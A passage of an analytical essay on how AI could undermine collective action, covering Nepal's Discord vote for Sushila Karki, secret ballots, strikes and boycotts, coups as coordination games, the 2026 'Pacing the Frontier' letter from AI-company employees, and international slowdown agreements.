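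After Oli resigned, the army's leaders asked Hami Nepal to suggest an interim leader. More than 10,000 people, many of them Nepalis living abroad, debated the question on Discord, and about 6,000 more followed on YouTube, according to Al Jazeera's *How Nepal’s Gen Z used gaming app Discord to pick PM*. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for opposing corruption. StratNews Global reports that members of the group said they had then persuaded the president and the army chief to appoint her. She took office on 12 September.

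The Discord vote that chose Sushila Karki in Nepal would have been easy to rig. *Nepal’s Gen Z Overthrows Government, Chooses Sushila Karki via Discord Vote* (2025), a blog post that draws on other reports, says that about 7,700 people had voted by the time Karki passed 50 per cent, and that nobody could verify who or where they were. If those figures are right, 4,000 fake accounts voting for a single rival would have beaten her. A swarm of AI accounts could also have joined the debate for hours before the vote.

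This case counts against the ranking, because an easy, anonymous and remote vote helped to choose a head of government. There is no sign that the vote was rigged, perhaps because it happened too quickly for anyone to prepare. It also mattered only because protesters had already brought down a government in the streets, at great sacrifice. Karki's reputation probably made her acceptable to many people who hadn't voted, so the poll may have worked mainly as a focal point. An early election later brought a new party to power, according to CIVICUS's *Voting on Discord Was a Very Gen Z Way of Doing Politics* (2026), so the unverified result didn't have to last long.

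The protesters had more trouble with trust. One told DW that the vandalism was the work of "infiltrators", mostly older men who had pushed their way into the crowd. He may have been right, or he may have been protecting the movement's reputation. It is hard to prove who belongs to a protest that has no formal leaders or list of members. A few fake accounts calling for arson could cause the same problem online, and the government could use their posts to justify a crackdown.

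### Why voting is safer than signing a petition

Voting ranks lower in the table than its ease and secrecy would suggest, because election officials check each person against a list of voters before that person casts a secret ballot. This check stops a machine from casting votes in bulk the way it can post comments. AI can still influence a close election by persuading voters or giving them the wrong deadline. A dictator who controls the count can falsify the result without AI.

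Voters also depend less on one another. If the ballot is secret, a person who votes against a ruler is safe even if nobody else does, so fake supporters of the ruler are less able to scare people away. They could still make an opposing candidate look hopeless and persuade people not to bother voting.

Strikes and boycotts differ in a similar way. Warehouse workers often know one another, and they can see who has stayed out. Someone boycotting a coffee chain can't see how many other people have stopped buying its coffee. If fake customers posted that the boycott was over, real boycotters would have little evidence against it. Some strikes are more like boycotts, though. Delivery drivers who get their work through an app may never have met and may have no shared workplace, so an employer could mislead them about one another more easily than it could mislead nurses on the same ward.

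Protests are still partly exposed even when the crowd is visible. The threats before the Hong Kong march suggest that when taking part requires more effort or risk, it is harder to fake but also easier to prevent.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Soldiers and officials can check a ruler by refusing orders, but a ruler can also lose power to a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games among military officers. He argues that most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they go along with the coup and it succeeds.

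A simple calculation shows why expectations can matter so much. Let q be the chance of success that an officer expects, F the penalty for joining a coup that fails, and R the penalty for opposing one that succeeds. On average, joining costs (1 − q) × F and opposing costs q × R. The officer therefore does better to join when

q > F / (F + R).

If the penalty for joining a failed plot (F) equals the penalty for opposing a successful one (R), the officer joins once success seems more likely than not. If failed plotters are executed and defeated opponents only lose their posts, F might be nine times R, and the officer would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of success. The formula leaves out the officer's opinion of the government. Real officers have loyalties, so it is incomplete, but it shows how people could join a side they dislike.

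AI could make a coup appear to be succeeding for a few hours, which may be all the plotters need. They might broadcast a fake surrender by the defence minister, or phone a colonel in a friend's voice and claim that the friend's regiment has joined. A government could use the same methods against soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, by convincing each unit that all the others are obeying.

Coordination among officers is the clearest exception to the pattern. Officers know one another, can easily check each other's identities, and could die if they make a mistake. Yet a short-lived false belief could still decide the result, because they may not have time to call the colleagues they have trusted for years.

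Wider suspicion of recordings might protect governments from coups, since plotters would find it harder to convince anyone that they had won. But a president who appeared on video to deny a coup would face the same suspicion. Militaries can agree in advance how commanders will confirm orders, for example in person or with codes that someone using a voice clone wouldn't know.

Whistleblowers can act alone, but they need others to believe them. A government could dismiss a real recording by claiming that AI had made it, and the whistleblower might have to reveal more about themselves to prove that it was real.

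### A letter from the people who build AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the most advanced AI development if that became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories at launch. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports 1,273 by 30 July, all verified.

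Employees of rival companies signed the same letter even though they worked with modern AI every day. The letter's design probably helped. The organisers verified signatories, so people could hide their names and still be counted. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first signatories were anonymous. This is a small, low-tech version of what proof of personhood is meant to achieve. Famous signatories, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also showed more cautious colleagues that they wouldn't be alone.

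The letter's wording made it easy to agree with. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises it for asking only for preparations, not for a slowdown now, and for leaving the worst dangers vague. People with quite different fears could therefore sign the same text. But the AI safety researcher Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. AI mediation similarly aims for wording that people with different views can accept, and it has the same drawback.

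The letter is weak evidence that employees could coordinate against their employers, because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it and signing is unlikely to have angered management there. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that signatories made up only about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranging from 9.8 per cent at Anthropic to 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the companies "could just stop". That is a fair challenge to a chief executive, though less fair when the signatory is a junior engineer.

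An earlier letter by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged both companies to refuse the US Department of War permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were trying to create common knowledge between two workforces that couldn't easily meet.

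Signing letters may also get riskier as disagreements sharpen. In October 2026 Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade" on AI safety, in which more and more people say publicly what they had kept to themselves. He supports the cause, so he may be too quick to see one. He also mentioned that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. If their colleagues suspect the firings were connected to speaking out, they may hesitate to sign the next letter, whatever the real reason was.

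### Agreements between states

The employees want governments involved because a company that slows down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the same problem arises between countries, and that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides.

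A hypothetical example shows how verification could change a state's best choice. Suppose two states each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a state that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each state does better to race whatever the other does. If inspections and penalties cut the value of racing alone to 2, a state does better to slow down when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

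AI could affect that belief, for instance through fabricated satellite images of a secret data centre. But governments have intelligence services, know who the other parties are and can demand an inspection, so this form belongs at the bottom of the table. The small number of people involved is also a weakness. Misleading a few ministers could be enough, so a biased AI assistant that prepared their briefings might do more damage than a million fake accounts.

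Companies also need help coordinating, because they can hardly do so if they fear that competition law forbids them to talk. Mowshowitz interprets a September 2026 White House accord as permission for AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards.

### Losing leverage without losing coordination

The table compares how easily AI could interfere with people acting together. A ranking by how much leverage they have when they do act together would look quite different. Coordination has failed if few workers join a strike that most of them want, but if they all join and machines keep the warehouse running, they have coordinated successfully and still lost their leverage.

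Strikes would probably move from near the bottom of the table to the top, along with refusal by soldiers and officials, because AI could replace the people whose refusal matters. Boycotts would move down, because an automated factory still needs customers unless it sells mainly to other machines or to the state. Voting doesn't depend directly on voters' work, so a government may have to leave office even if the economy no longer needs the people who voted against it. But votes can remove a government only while somebody will enforce the result, and a ruler with obedient machines in place of police and soldiers could ignore the result.

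The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may face this problem early. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were already writing most of the code added to the company's codebase. If the 533 Anthropic employees who had signed by launch day all stopped work, the company would still lose many of the people who decide what to build, but the loss might harm it less each year, however well they organised.

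The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A secret ballot can show union members what their colleagues think, but it won't help if the employer no longer needs them. To prepare for that, they would have to secure rights or a share of the profits while they can still stop the work.

It can be hard to tell which kind of loss has occurred, because people are less willing to join a strike they expect to fail. An employer could take advantage of this without lying, for example by having its chatbot tell each worker accurately how much of the work machines could now do.
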